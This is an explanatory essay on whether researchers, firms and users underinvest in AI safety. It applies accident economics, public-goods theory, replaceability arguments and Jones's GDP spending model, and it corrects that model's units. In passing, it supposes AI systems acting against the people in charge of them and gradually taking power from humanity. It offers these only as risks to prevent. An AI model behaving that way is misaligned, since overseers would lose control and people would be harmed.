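# Do researchers, firms and users invest too little in AI safety?

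## What does it mean to do too little for AI safety?

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or systems that act against the wishes of the people in charge of them. Researchers study these systems, companies train and sell them, and a large part of the public now uses them, so all three groups can make harm more or less likely. Whether they do enough to prevent it is partly an economic question. Whoever prevents a harm gives up money, time or other opportunities to do so, while most of the people protected are strangers. Economists have studied the same problem in pollution and road accidents, and they usually predict that people will take too little care.

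Safety effort means spending time or money, moving more slowly, or taking a personal risk to make harm from AI less likely or less severe. A researcher does this when she chooses a topic because it matters for safety, although another would do more for her career, or when she risks her standing by telling her managers that a system looks dangerous. A firm does it when it tests a model for another month before release, which costs money for salaries and computing and gives rivals a month to catch up. For a user, it can be as small as reading through what an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software, accounts or other tools) is about to send, buy or delete.

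The private value of a safety effort is its value to the person or firm that makes it. Its social value is its value to everyone it affects, including that person or firm. Underinvestment means making so little safety effort that one more unit would have a social value greater than its cost. The size of a budget alone therefore doesn't show whether it is too little.

### The basic model

The standard starting point is a model from the economics of accident law. In *Liability for accidents* (2008), Steven Shavell describes a party who spends money on care to make an accident less likely. The best level of care for society minimizes the sum of this spending and the expected harm.

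A small extension covers the case of AI. Let effort e cost c(e), and let a harm worth H occur with probability p(e). More effort lowers the probability, but each further unit lowers it by less and costs at least as much as the unit before. The actor bears only a share s of the harm. A self-interested actor then minimises c(e) + s·p(e)·H, and stops where

−s·p′(e)·H = c′(e).

Here p′(e) is the change in probability from one more unit of effort. It is negative, hence the minus sign. In words: the actor keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it saves *the actor* in expected harm. Society would count all of the harm, and would stop where

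−p′(e)·H = c′(e),

which is the point where the next unit costs as much as it saves *everyone*.

When s is below 1, the actor stops short of the level of effort that would be best for society. The next unit of effort would still reduce the harm to other people, but the actor has no selfish reason to count that benefit. Dividing the actor's equation by s shows that the next unit's benefit to society is 1/s times its cost. If the actor bears a tenth of the harm (s = 0.1), that benefit is about ten times the cost.

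The gap in effort is usually smaller than the gap in value. Suppose that doubling the effort halves the probability of harm, and that each unit of effort costs the same. Then an actor's effort grows with the square root of the share of the harm it bears, so an actor who bears a hundredth of the harm makes a tenth of the ideal effort. The size of the gap depends on these assumptions. For example, it is smaller when the first few units of precaution remove most of the risk, because even a selfish actor buys those units.

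Someone who cares about strangers, as people often do, will act as though s were larger than the share that falls on her personally. The actor's costs can also differ from society's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, points out that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The firm counts all of that loss as a cost, but much of it is a transfer for society, since the rival gains what the firm loses. A firm that bore all of the harm could therefore still test too little.

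To compare H with a cost, we have to express it in money, which is difficult when the harm is death. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure describes trade-offs over small risks, not the price at which someone would give up their life. It is also a private value, because it measures what people pay for their own safety. The social value of cutting a risk that many people share is the sum of the value to each of them, and an individual who considers only her own death leaves out nearly all of that sum.

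### Externalities and public goods

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the actor. In the model, it is the part of the harm, 1 − s, that the actor does not bear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that lets people create intimate images of someone without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. The report says the problem is worse when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

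AI agents put users in the same position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that orders supplies for a business. The order affects the vendor's stock, a rival's revenue and the manufacturer's cash, and if the item is critical to safety, it also affects the risk to workers. None of these businesses or workers agreed to let the agent act. The user could have checked the order but bears only a fraction of the harm from a mistake, and the agent can repeat the mistake dozens of times before anyone looks.

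Shavell distinguishes the level of care, such as how carefully someone drives, from the level of activity, such as how many miles they drive. A company can test each model properly and still release too many, or put them to too many uses. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy capable AI, which attackers might breach, and how much to spend on defence. When outsiders bear part of the cost of a breach, the firm deploys at least as much as is best for society, and may deploy more. Safety effort therefore includes moving more slowly and using AI less.

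Much safety work is also close to a public good, which is something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it and that one person's use does not use up. Clean air is the usual example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that knowledge about safety is largely a public good, since a technique for making models more robust can protect people far from the laboratory that paid for it. But producing that knowledge takes computing power, funding and skilled people, which are all scarce. Those who provide them bear the full cost, while many others share the benefits. This encourages free riding, which means relying on others to supply a public good instead of contributing.

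Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, derive this result for benchmarks, the standard tests the public uses to compare AI systems. A valid benchmark is useful to everyone who has to judge those systems, but its producer captures only a fraction α of that value. The algebra is the same as in the model above, with α in place of s, and the producer invests too little whenever α is below 1. This proves that there is a shortfall but not how large it is, which depends on α and on how quickly further investment stops helping.

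### Total effort, best effort, weakest effort

Free riding looks different depending on how individual efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian builds on work by Jack Hirshleifer to compare three ways they can combine. Varian was motivated by computer security, where many programmers and administrators jointly keep a system running. Each person in his model benefits if the system works and bears the cost of their own effort.

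Sometimes only total effort matters, as in Varian's example of a wall around a city. A shared stock of tests and reported faults would be a rough equivalent in AI. Under his assumptions, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, up to the point that suits that person, and everybody else free rides. Total effort is always below the social optimum. The shortfall grows as more identical people join, because the ideal amount rises with the number of people who benefit while the amount supplied stays the same.

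Sometimes only the best single effort matters. This is true of published safety methods, because once one group has found a good method, another group gains little by finding a worse one. Blomquist and colleagues put breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a certain property) in this class. In Varian's model, the shortfall is the same as when total effort matters, because one party acts and weighs only its own gain. Another practical worry is who acts, since the party that gains most from a solution may not be the one that could find it most easily.

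Sometimes the outcome depends on the weakest effort, as when one careless release makes a dangerous model available to everyone. Nobody can free ride in the usual sense, because no amount of care by one developer makes up for carelessness by another. Each developer therefore matches the least careful one. Varian finds that if all parties are identical, there need be no shortfall, however many there are. But low effort by everyone is also stable, since no developer gains by being careful alone. Varian also counts only the people whose effort affects the outcome. If bystanders suffer too, as they would from a dangerous AI system, even identical developers do too little.

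Real developers differ in their costs, and the one for whom care is most expensive sets the level for all. A larger group is more likely to include a developer with very high costs, so reliability falls as the group grows. When reliability depends on total effort, it rises with group size instead, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can supply effort at low cost.

Many AI risks combine these cases. One laboratory may be enough to invent a safety method, but if the danger comes from any developer that fails to use it, every developer has to adopt it. Funding can produce the method without making developers any more likely to use it.

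### When the conclusion fails

The prediction of too little effort rests on assumptions, and there are at least three ways for it to be wrong.

The actor may already bear the full cost of the harm he causes. If the law makes him pay for all of it, s equals 1, the two equations coincide, and self-interest leads him to take the right amount of care. Shavell shows that a negligence rule, under which only careless injurers pay, has the same effect on care if courts set the required standard correctly. Varian adds that weakest-effort problems generally require a rule of this kind, because charging for harm isn't enough. Even without a court, a firm has the same incentive to take care if customers know the risks of its product perfectly, because they pay less for a dangerous one.

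By some benchmarks, one company can invest too much in safety while another in the same supply chain invests too little. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry, since a safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and helps it win business from rivals. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not repay it for all the benefit it creates. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main welfare measure does not directly count harm to consumers from accidents, so the model is not evidence that anyone spends too much on preventing disasters.

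How close s comes to 1 in practice depends on the harm. An injurer cannot pay more than it owns, so for a harm a hundred times a firm's assets, liability alone makes s at most a hundredth. Injurers also escape liability when nobody can trace the harm to them. If that happens half the time, Shavell's analysis implies that courts should double the damages in the other half, but doubling has no effect on a firm that is already bankrupt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds market discipline weakest for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the firm's customers, and expects insurers to be most useful there (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the study). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) observes that liability for an event that kills everyone has no effect because nobody survives to pay. It proposes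 making developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows.

Even without liability, s is above zero for a disaster that would also ruin the actor. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximising firms develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. When the firms are level, both pause if their systems are only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, but they race if their systems are further ahead. Selfish firms can thus take costly precautions, though in this model they do so only to protect their own profits.

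Second, the prediction fails if the effort does not reduce harm. If p′(e) is zero, the right amount of effort is zero, however terrible the harm. A researcher who raises a concern that her managers already know about may change nothing. An effort can also backfire. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, describes a climber who will certainly fall at some point, and whose chalk only lets her get higher before she does. If a safety measure only postponed an AI system's first failure until the system was more powerful, and failures got worse with power, the measure would raise expected harm. This conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. If failure is not certain, a measure that prevents some failures altogether can be worth having.

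Finally, safety effort can deprive other people of benefits, for example by delaying a medical system that would help patients. Suppose one more unit of effort deprives other people of d′(e) in benefits. The socially optimal level of effort then satisfies −p′(e)·H = c′(e) + d′(e), but a selfish actor ignores d′(e), just as it ignores other people's share of the harm. Ignoring the harm to others leads to too little effort, while ignoring their lost benefits leads to too much. The actor does too much overall if, at its stopping point, the next unit of effort would take more from others in benefits than it would spare them in harm. Law can also lead to too much effort. Shavell notes that when courts make mistakes about who was negligent, firms may take excessive care to avoid a wrongful finding.

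### What could show a shortfall

Someone who claims underinvestment has to show that one more unit of effort would benefit society as a whole by more than it costs. The direct way to do this is to estimate the harm, the cost and the effect of the effort. The effect is usually the hardest to estimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence on how well current risk management works in the real world remains limited.

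Studying changes in s can avoid part of the problem. Suppose a new law makes firms pay for a kind of harm that victims used to bear. If the firms then test more, and the harm falls by more than the extra tests cost, their earlier effort was too low. Comparing spending within one firm could also help. If a company spends far more per dollar of expected loss on protecting its own secrets than on protecting strangers, and the measures work about equally well, it is behaving as the model predicts.

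Low spending on AI safety does not by itself show that too little is being done. The useful measures might be cheap, or nobody might yet know how to turn more money into less risk. Spending is hard to measure too, because much safety work also makes systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues give reliability improvements as one example, and they warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as safety. A company's safety spending can therefore look high or low depending on which work is counted.

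An actor who expects almost no harm will make almost no effort even at s = 1, which looks exactly like free riding from outside. If the belief is right, that effort is enough. If it is wrong, the effort is too small, but making the actor pay for harm would do little to increase it until the belief changed. Evidence that the same people expect serious harm and do little to prevent it would therefore be more informative than a budget figure, especially if they also named a precaution they thought worthwhile for society but too expensive for themselves.

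## Why would people take risks with AI that could kill them too?

A developer whose AI system killed everyone would die too, and so would their family. That sets AI apart from most examples of an externality, such as pollution from a factory whose owner can live upstream. If the danger is as bad as some people say, developers already have a strong reason to be careful. If they carry on anyway, perhaps they don't believe in the danger.

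Katja Grace answered this objection in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A developer who fears dying has a reason to avoid catastrophe, but that reason is only as strong as the value he puts on his own life and on the people he cares about, while the harm to society is eight billion lives. In the model from the previous section, his share of the harm, s, is about one in eight billion, so he will take more risk than is best for society whenever the risky act also brings him something he wants. He has to live long enough to enjoy it, but he can expect to if the catastrophe is unlikely or decades away.

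In Grace's first case, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. She thinks the AI has bad motives and that giving resources to such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and she cares about this. But her one purchase adds very little to the problem, so she won't pay another $9,900 to avoid it. If she values her own life at $10 million, it would be worth paying $9,900 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, but hiring the AI lawyer once adds far less risk than that.

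In the second case, someone can either deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. He believes that models above some unknown size threaten humanity's existence, and he gives this one a 1% chance of being that large. He values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as his career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to him than losing a tenth of his career, so he deploys. If stopping would end his career, he would have to value humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as his career for stopping to be the better choice.

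### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher could lower the chance that everyone dies by one in a billion by working unpaid on a safety problem for several months, which would cost her $100,000. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million for everyone, the work is worth one cent to her ($10 million divided by a billion). It is also worth a cent to each of the other people on Earth, so its total value to all eight billion is about $80 million, or 800 times its cost. Together they would gladly cover her $100,000, but nobody can collect such small contributions from eight billion people.

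A purely selfish researcher would never do this, but one who cares a little about strangers might. One billionth of eight billion people is eight people, so the act saves eight lives on average, at a cost of $12,500 each. That is 1/800 of the value she puts on her own life, so she should act if she values a stranger's life at more than that. Selfishness alone therefore explains a refusal only if it is nearly total.

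People's spending suggests that strangers do matter that little to them, though most would probably say otherwise. *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimates that giving about $3,000 to a malaria programme in Nigeria could save one life. At that price, $100,000 would save about 33 people. Few people give away nearly that much, which AI Impacts cites as evidence that they give strangers little weight. Someone who believes the estimate and could afford another $3,000, but keeps the money, is acting as though a stranger were worth less than 1/3,000 of herself. Very weak altruism could therefore explain the researcher's refusal after all. She might also refuse because she has a limited amount to spend on strangers and malaria programmes help them more per dollar, although society would gain from both.

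The total cost also matters, since many people could not raise $100,000 for any purpose. An act that cost $100 and lowered the risk by one in a trillion would cost the same per life saved, but the expense would be a much weaker excuse for not doing it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The example uses an American life value for the whole world. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated averages from $107,000 in the poorest group of countries to $6.4 million in the richest, with single countries as low as $45,000. The low figures reflect how little money people there have to spend on safety. Even at $45,000 per life, the eight lives are worth $360,000, still more than three times the cost. Judy Chevalier's calculation, which Gans reports in *I think we will be ok*, suggests a value of about $750,000 per life based on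 public spending on protection against asteroids. This would make the act worth $6 million. The US Department of Transportation, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), uses $14.2 million for 2025. The choice of life value greatly changes the size of the gap, but the gap remains at every one of these values.

The example's assumption that eight billion lives matter eight billion times as much as one is more doubtful. A person who valued each stranger at 1/800 of herself and added them up would value humanity at ten million times her own life, but the man in Grace's second case values it at less than ten careers. Like him, many people may care about humanity as one large and important thing whose value doesn't grow with the number of people in it (a later section covers the psychology of large numbers). For them, a one-in-a-billion change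 in humanity's prospects is worth almost nothing.

Nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change in the chance of extinction, and often it isn't clear whether an act raises or lowers that chance. If the researcher thinks her work has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a billion and a 40% chance of raising it by as much, it saves 1.6 lives on average, at $62,500 each. That is still an excellent deal for society, but she now has to value a stranger's life at least 1/160 as much as her own to want to do it.

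Even good technical safety work can increase the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can) describes how a published safety technique might raise the risk of extinction. The technique could make a dangerous system just safe enough for a selfish actor to launch it, even though the launch would still be too risky for humanity. A researcher who worries about this has an unselfish reason to hold back. But she should look for work that she is more confident will reduce the risk before she concludes that nothing is worth doing.

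### The chief executive's choice

A chief executive has far more influence than a single researcher. Suppose that releasing a model on schedule, instead of after more safety work, raises the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point. If the executive values their own life at $10 million, the added risk to it is equivalent to losing $100,000. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the same figure for a 1% risk of death in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), and he notes that it exceeds a year of GDP per person. So the objection at the start of this section is partly right here, because a selfish executive wouldn't take the risk for a $50,000 bonus, though they would for $10 million in shares.

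The very rich may value their lives at more than $10 million. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found that in affluent countries a 1% rise in income goes with a rise of about 0.55% in the value of a statistical life. Applying this to an executive with a hundred times the average income stretches a comparison between countries well beyond its proper use, but it would put the value of his life at about $126 million and the cost of the risk to him at about $1.3 million. If he also has five relatives whom he values as highly as himself, the cost rises to just under $8 million. A founder could easily have more than that at stake in a release.

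For the rest of the world, the same percentage point means 80 million deaths on average. Valued at $10 million each, those lives are worth $800 trillion, and even at $45,000 each they are worth $3.6 trillion. If the executive stood to gain $100 million and ignored the risk to himself, he would break even if he valued each stranger's life at $1.25. Ordinary weak altruism was enough to explain why the researcher did nothing, but it doesn't explain why the executive would go ahead, at least if he adds up the lives and accepts the percentage point. If he does go ahead, he probably rejects the adding up or the percentage point, expects benefits to strangers that outweigh the deaths, or thinks the risk will arise whatever he does.

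### "Someone else will build it"

The second half of Grace's argument is replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a given person did not. If other people will use dangerous AI systems anyway, a person who refuses gives up the benefit and prevents hardly any harm. Everyone may then use them, including people who would have refused if the decision had been theirs alone.

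In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who thinks the company will probably destroy the world. In their example, if she leaves, OpenAI will do it without her, and if OpenAI shuts down, Google will do it instead. If she stays, she gets a six- or seven-figure salary, interesting equipment, the respect of important people and, if everyone survives, perhaps a share of great power. They also quote Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that he had held back from AI until he realised it would happen with or without him, and that he would "rather be a participant".

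Suppose that if an actor holds back, someone else creates the same risk with probability r. Holding back then removes only 1 − r of the risk. If the executive above thinks r is 90%, the personal cost of his early release drops from $100,000 to $10,000, and the expected deaths drop from 80 million to 8 million. His gain stays the same, because he gets the money only if his own company makes the release. This replaceability makes the risky choice more attractive to a selfish person. For someone who cares about other people, it is a good excuse only when r is very close to 1. The researcher's $100,000 act, for example, remains worth its cost to society until r passes 799/800.

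When r really is that high, one person who holds back barely reduces the risk, so she isn't underinvesting in safety by carrying on. The group is still underinvesting, because a joint decision to stop would have removed the whole risk.

In a stronger version of the argument, the replacement is worse. According to Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, people inside AI laboratories reason that if they don't build it, someone less responsible will. Grace described the same worry in TIME and wrote that the less responsible party might be a laboratory in China. If a cautious firm would add one percentage point of risk and its replacement would add two, the cautious firm makes the world safer by carrying on. This can be true of one firm, but several rivals cannot all be the most careful, though each has a reason to believe it is.

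An engineer at a large company is probably largely replaceable, because the company can hire the next-best candidate and loses only the difference between the two. The leading companies are harder to replace. Borretti points out in *On Inevitability* that only America and China are in the race, and that the same few companies keep producing the advances. If one of those companies stopped, the others would probably change what they do, at least somewhat.

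People disagree about whether a pause by a whole country would reduce the danger or increase it, as well as by how much. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, argued for holding off until we are far more confident that it is safe, and a debate followed in the comments. Carl Shulman, who opposes a pause by the United States alone, said that it would narrow the American lead over China and so leave less room for safety work at the most dangerous stage. Another commenter, Larks, replied that the rival might feel less hurried and pause too, or might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, also expected rivals to slow down without American research to imitate. Shulman granted that copying matters somewhat but still expected the gap to close. None of them had data on an actual pause, so these are only plausible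 guesses, but none argued that a rival would fully replace the lost work.

Grace has since limited her own argument in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), which compares AI developers to cities that each rush to bring in a wooden horse before their enemies get one. The horses may hold treasure or soldiers, and the fact that other cities are racing doesn't make it wise to bring in the biggest horse. If the systems are dangerous enough, people who race ahead are making a mistake even by selfish standards, and something other than an externality must explain why they do it.

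### Do developers already have enough at stake?

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, argued the opposite in a comment on Sharpe's essay. A factory can dump its waste on other people, but extinction would also kill an AI company's own engineers and investors and wipe out billions of dollars in equity. The main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, are widely shared too. Barnett concludes that each company's private calculation already contains "a big slice of the social calculus". On his view, companies that move fast do so because they think the risk is small or the benefits are large. If so, the dispute is about facts and forecasts, and incentives aren't pushing everyone to act against the common interest.

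A developer's own death would be only one in eight billion, but he still makes the right choice for society if his share of the benefits is equally small. Suppose faster development brings every person, developers included, a benefit of b and an expected harm of h. A selfish developer goes ahead if b is greater than h, and so would a society that added up b and h for everyone.

This argument weakens if the developer also receives a private gain, G, because he then goes ahead whenever b + G is greater than h. Suppose the risk is one percentage point, a harm worth $100,000 to each person, and the benefits are worth $60,000 to each. Everyone else is $40,000 worse off, which adds up to $320 trillion across the world, but a developer with a private gain of $1 million still goes ahead. G includes salaries, shares, status and the power that comes from controlling the most advanced systems. For a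 company that is falling behind, G may be its survival. Barnett's conclusion therefore holds only if G is small compared with h − b, or if b is already larger than h.

He believes that b is larger. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett justifies acceleration by what he expects it to do for the billions of people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom shows how far this kind of reasoning can go in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average. Suppose also that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, the launch raises life expectancy as long as

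(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If the launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be a third.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that a 90% risk would be acceptable. Bostrom finds that when waiting makes the launch safer, a high risk usually justifies a delay, though typically one of less than ten years. But the calculation does undermine the idea that people would build something with a 10% or 20% chance of killing them only if they were reckless or didn't believe in the danger. They might want to live for a very long time and see no other way to do it. Everyone else alive faces the same gamble, so there need not be an externality among the living.

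But future generations would bear the harm of extinction and have no say. Bostrom sets them aside in this paper. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives an idea of how much they matter. If the danger of a launch falls at a rate g each year, and the yearly risk of dying or going extinct while waiting is m, the best time to launch is when the danger has fallen to m/(m + g). With g at 10% and a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, humanity should wait until the danger is about 1%. A person who cares only about his own survival should instead use his own yearly risk of death as m. If he has 40 years left, that risk is about 2.5%, and he would launch when the danger is 20%.

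Barnett took his framework from a model by Jones, in which a single planner weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. Because a model with one decision-maker can't contain a coordination problem, it can't be used to rule one out. Jones himself told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the race between AI laboratories is "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each does better by racing although all would be better off if none did. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also disputes this, but for nearly the opposite reason to Barnett's. In its model, an agreement to stop would hold without enforcement if the risk of doom is at least 10% and each side thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good.

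Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger is extreme, agree with Barnett that incentives are not the main reason developers press ahead. They suspect that many developers have grown used to enormous risks, or repeat the warnings without quite believing them. Both sides explain this behaviour mainly by what developers believe, but they disagree about whether those beliefs are reasonable.

### Telling the explanations apart

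A developer who says there is a 10% chance of disaster and carries on may be ignoring other people's deaths, or he may think he is offering everyone a good bet. To learn more about his reasons, we could ask at what level of risk he would stop if he had to stop alone, and at what level he would stop if all his rivals stopped too. If he would stop at 5% with the others but only at 50% alone, competition is what keeps him going. Giving the same answer to both questions would rule out that explanation.

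Private gain needs a separate test, because even a developer without rivals could take too much risk for money or fame. A useful comparison is between people who agree about the risks and benefits but differ in what they stand to gain. If those with shares in AI companies want a faster pace than those without, private gain is probably part of the reason. This test would tend to understate its influence, since people with a large stake in a project also have a reason to talk themselves into a low estimate of the danger.

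The explanations also predict different reactions to bad news. If an executive with $10 million at stake sees evidence that his next release carries a 2% risk rather than 1%, his expected personal loss rises by only $100,000, so the evidence should hardly affect a selfish decision. But if he was going ahead because he thought the release was good for the world, he should reconsider, because the expected deaths have doubled from 80 million to 160 million.

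The laws a firm supports are evidence of why it takes risks. A firm that would like to slow down but fears its rivals should welcome a rule that binds all of them, while a firm that considers the risk worth taking should oppose it. Support is weak evidence when the rule would mainly hurt smaller competitors, and much better evidence when the supporter would lose the most. The best evidence on whether someone else would do the work anyway would be how long a job stayed empty after someone refused it, or how many months passed before another company produced what one had given up.

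## How much safety effort would be worth its cost, and how much is there?

We can learn little from one researcher's choice about how much a whole country should spend. Jones tried to estimate that amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starting with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think a catastrophe from AI is at least that likely over the next decade. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount to give up for protection from Covid, but he thought the comparison suggested that the right amount for AI might be large.

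### Jones's model

The model has one typical person, who stands for the whole American population, and one period of about ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is wellbeing from consumption during the period, and V is wellbeing from the rest of life if everyone survives. The factor β makes V count for slightly less because it comes later. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as safety spending rises. More safety spending means less consumption now but a better chance of living to enjoy the future. The best amount is the one at which another dollar would reduce wellbeing from consumption now by as much as it would raise expected wellbeing from the future.

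Jones calls this calculation selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. But the model calculates what selfish people would spend if they could all agree to pay, not what each would spend alone.

To compare V with money, Jones uses a value of a statistical life of $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The catastrophe would come after ten years, when a typical person now aged 40 would have 30 years left instead of 40, so he reduces the figure by a quarter. After discounting, the remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption.

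He also has to assume how large the risk is and how well spending works. In his main case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. An entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, or a quarter of a percentage point. Each further dollar achieves less than the one before, according to the formula

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−αx).

In this formula, δ₀ is the initial risk, φ is the removable share, and α sets how quickly spending works. Jones has no data on φ or α, so he tries a wide range of values. The main case gives an optimal spending level of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

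| Assumption changed | Lower value | Optimal share of GDP | Higher value | Optimal share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of risk that spending can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a statistical life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
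| Years until the catastrophe (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |
| Future generations that count (none) | – | – | one | 29.5% |

Counting one future generation has the largest effect in the table, because it more than triples the value at stake. The biggest reduction comes from assuming that spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones multiplies the initial risk, the removable share and the value of life, so halving any one of them has the same effect. The value of life is the best known of the three. Nobody knows what share of the risk money could remove, and estimates of the risk vary far more than the values in the table. The optimal budget can even fall when spending is more effective, because a smaller budget then removes most of the removable risk.

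Sometimes the best amount is zero. Let ξ be the part of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates, T the number of years, and W the value of eliminating all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile, approximately, only if

ξ · T · W > 1.

In the main case, W is 0.6 (half of a 1% risk, times 120), so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The product would drop below 1 if the risk were 0.1%, or if money were a fifth as effective. When Jones drew 10 million combinations of assumptions at random, with risks between 0% and 2%, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the draws and zero in 33%.

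### Are these figures too high?

A simple check suggests that they are. American GDP is about $85,000 per person. In Jones's main case, spending all of it on safety for a year would lower everyone's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 to a person whose life is valued at $10 million. Even if every dollar reduced risk as much as the first few do, the benefit would be only about $35,000. On these assumptions people shouldn't spend anything, yet the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade.

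The model seems to mix its units. It measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it counts only one year's cost for ten years of safety spending. If all ten years are counted, each result in the table for a ten-year period requires a risk ten times as high. The optimum is then 15.8% at a risk of 10%, not 1%, and 8.3% at a risk of 5%. At a risk of 1%, the best amount to spend is zero, and with the exact formula the first dollar is worth spending only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The random draws have the same problem, so their average is also too high.

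These figures come from a March 2025 draft. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the book chapter, still concludes in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios it considers.

Jones's conclusion still holds for people who expect a larger risk. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and at those levels optimal spending in the corrected model is still enormous. Counting one future generation would also bring the optimum in the main case back to about 5% of GDP. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't give the exact right number.

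*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion to Jones's. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk of extinction from AI, even at the very low estimates of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher. Since actual spending is close to 0% of world output, the paper calls the underinvestment "colossal". But the 10% figure assumes the spending would eliminate the risk completely. If safety work would barely reduce the risk, the right amount to spend on it could be much lower, even zero.

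### What the next billion dollars would have to achieve

People underinvest if an extra dollar of safety spending would bring more than a dollar of benefit, which is easier to judge than the ideal share of GDP. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. An extra $1 billion would therefore be worth spending for Americans alone if it lowered the risk of extinction by about three in ten million. If we instead counted everyone in the world and valued each life at $45,000, the lowest value that Viscusi and Masterman estimated for any country, the risk would have to fall by about three in a million.

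In Jones's main case, the first billion dollars falls short of the American threshold and returns about 40 cents on the dollar. But he set that rate by asking what a whole year's GDP could do, then assumed a smooth curve from the first dollar onward. The first billion would presumably go to the most promising projects and could do much better than the curve implies.

Other assumptions make safety work look far more effective. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models one laboratory that divides its computing power (compute) among research on more capable models (initially 50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). In this model, moving compute from customers to safety, with most of the extra safety work done early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial probability is 25%. Customers lose services worth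 about two months of average use.

In Gan's scenario, two months of one laboratory's services remove about a third of a very high risk, while in Jones's main case a year of American GDP removes a quarter of a low risk. Neither had measurements of how well safety research works. Gan describes the results as conditional on judgments about risk, and Jones chose his range to cover many possibilities. Their disagreement over effectiveness matters far more than whether a life is worth $5 million or $15 million.

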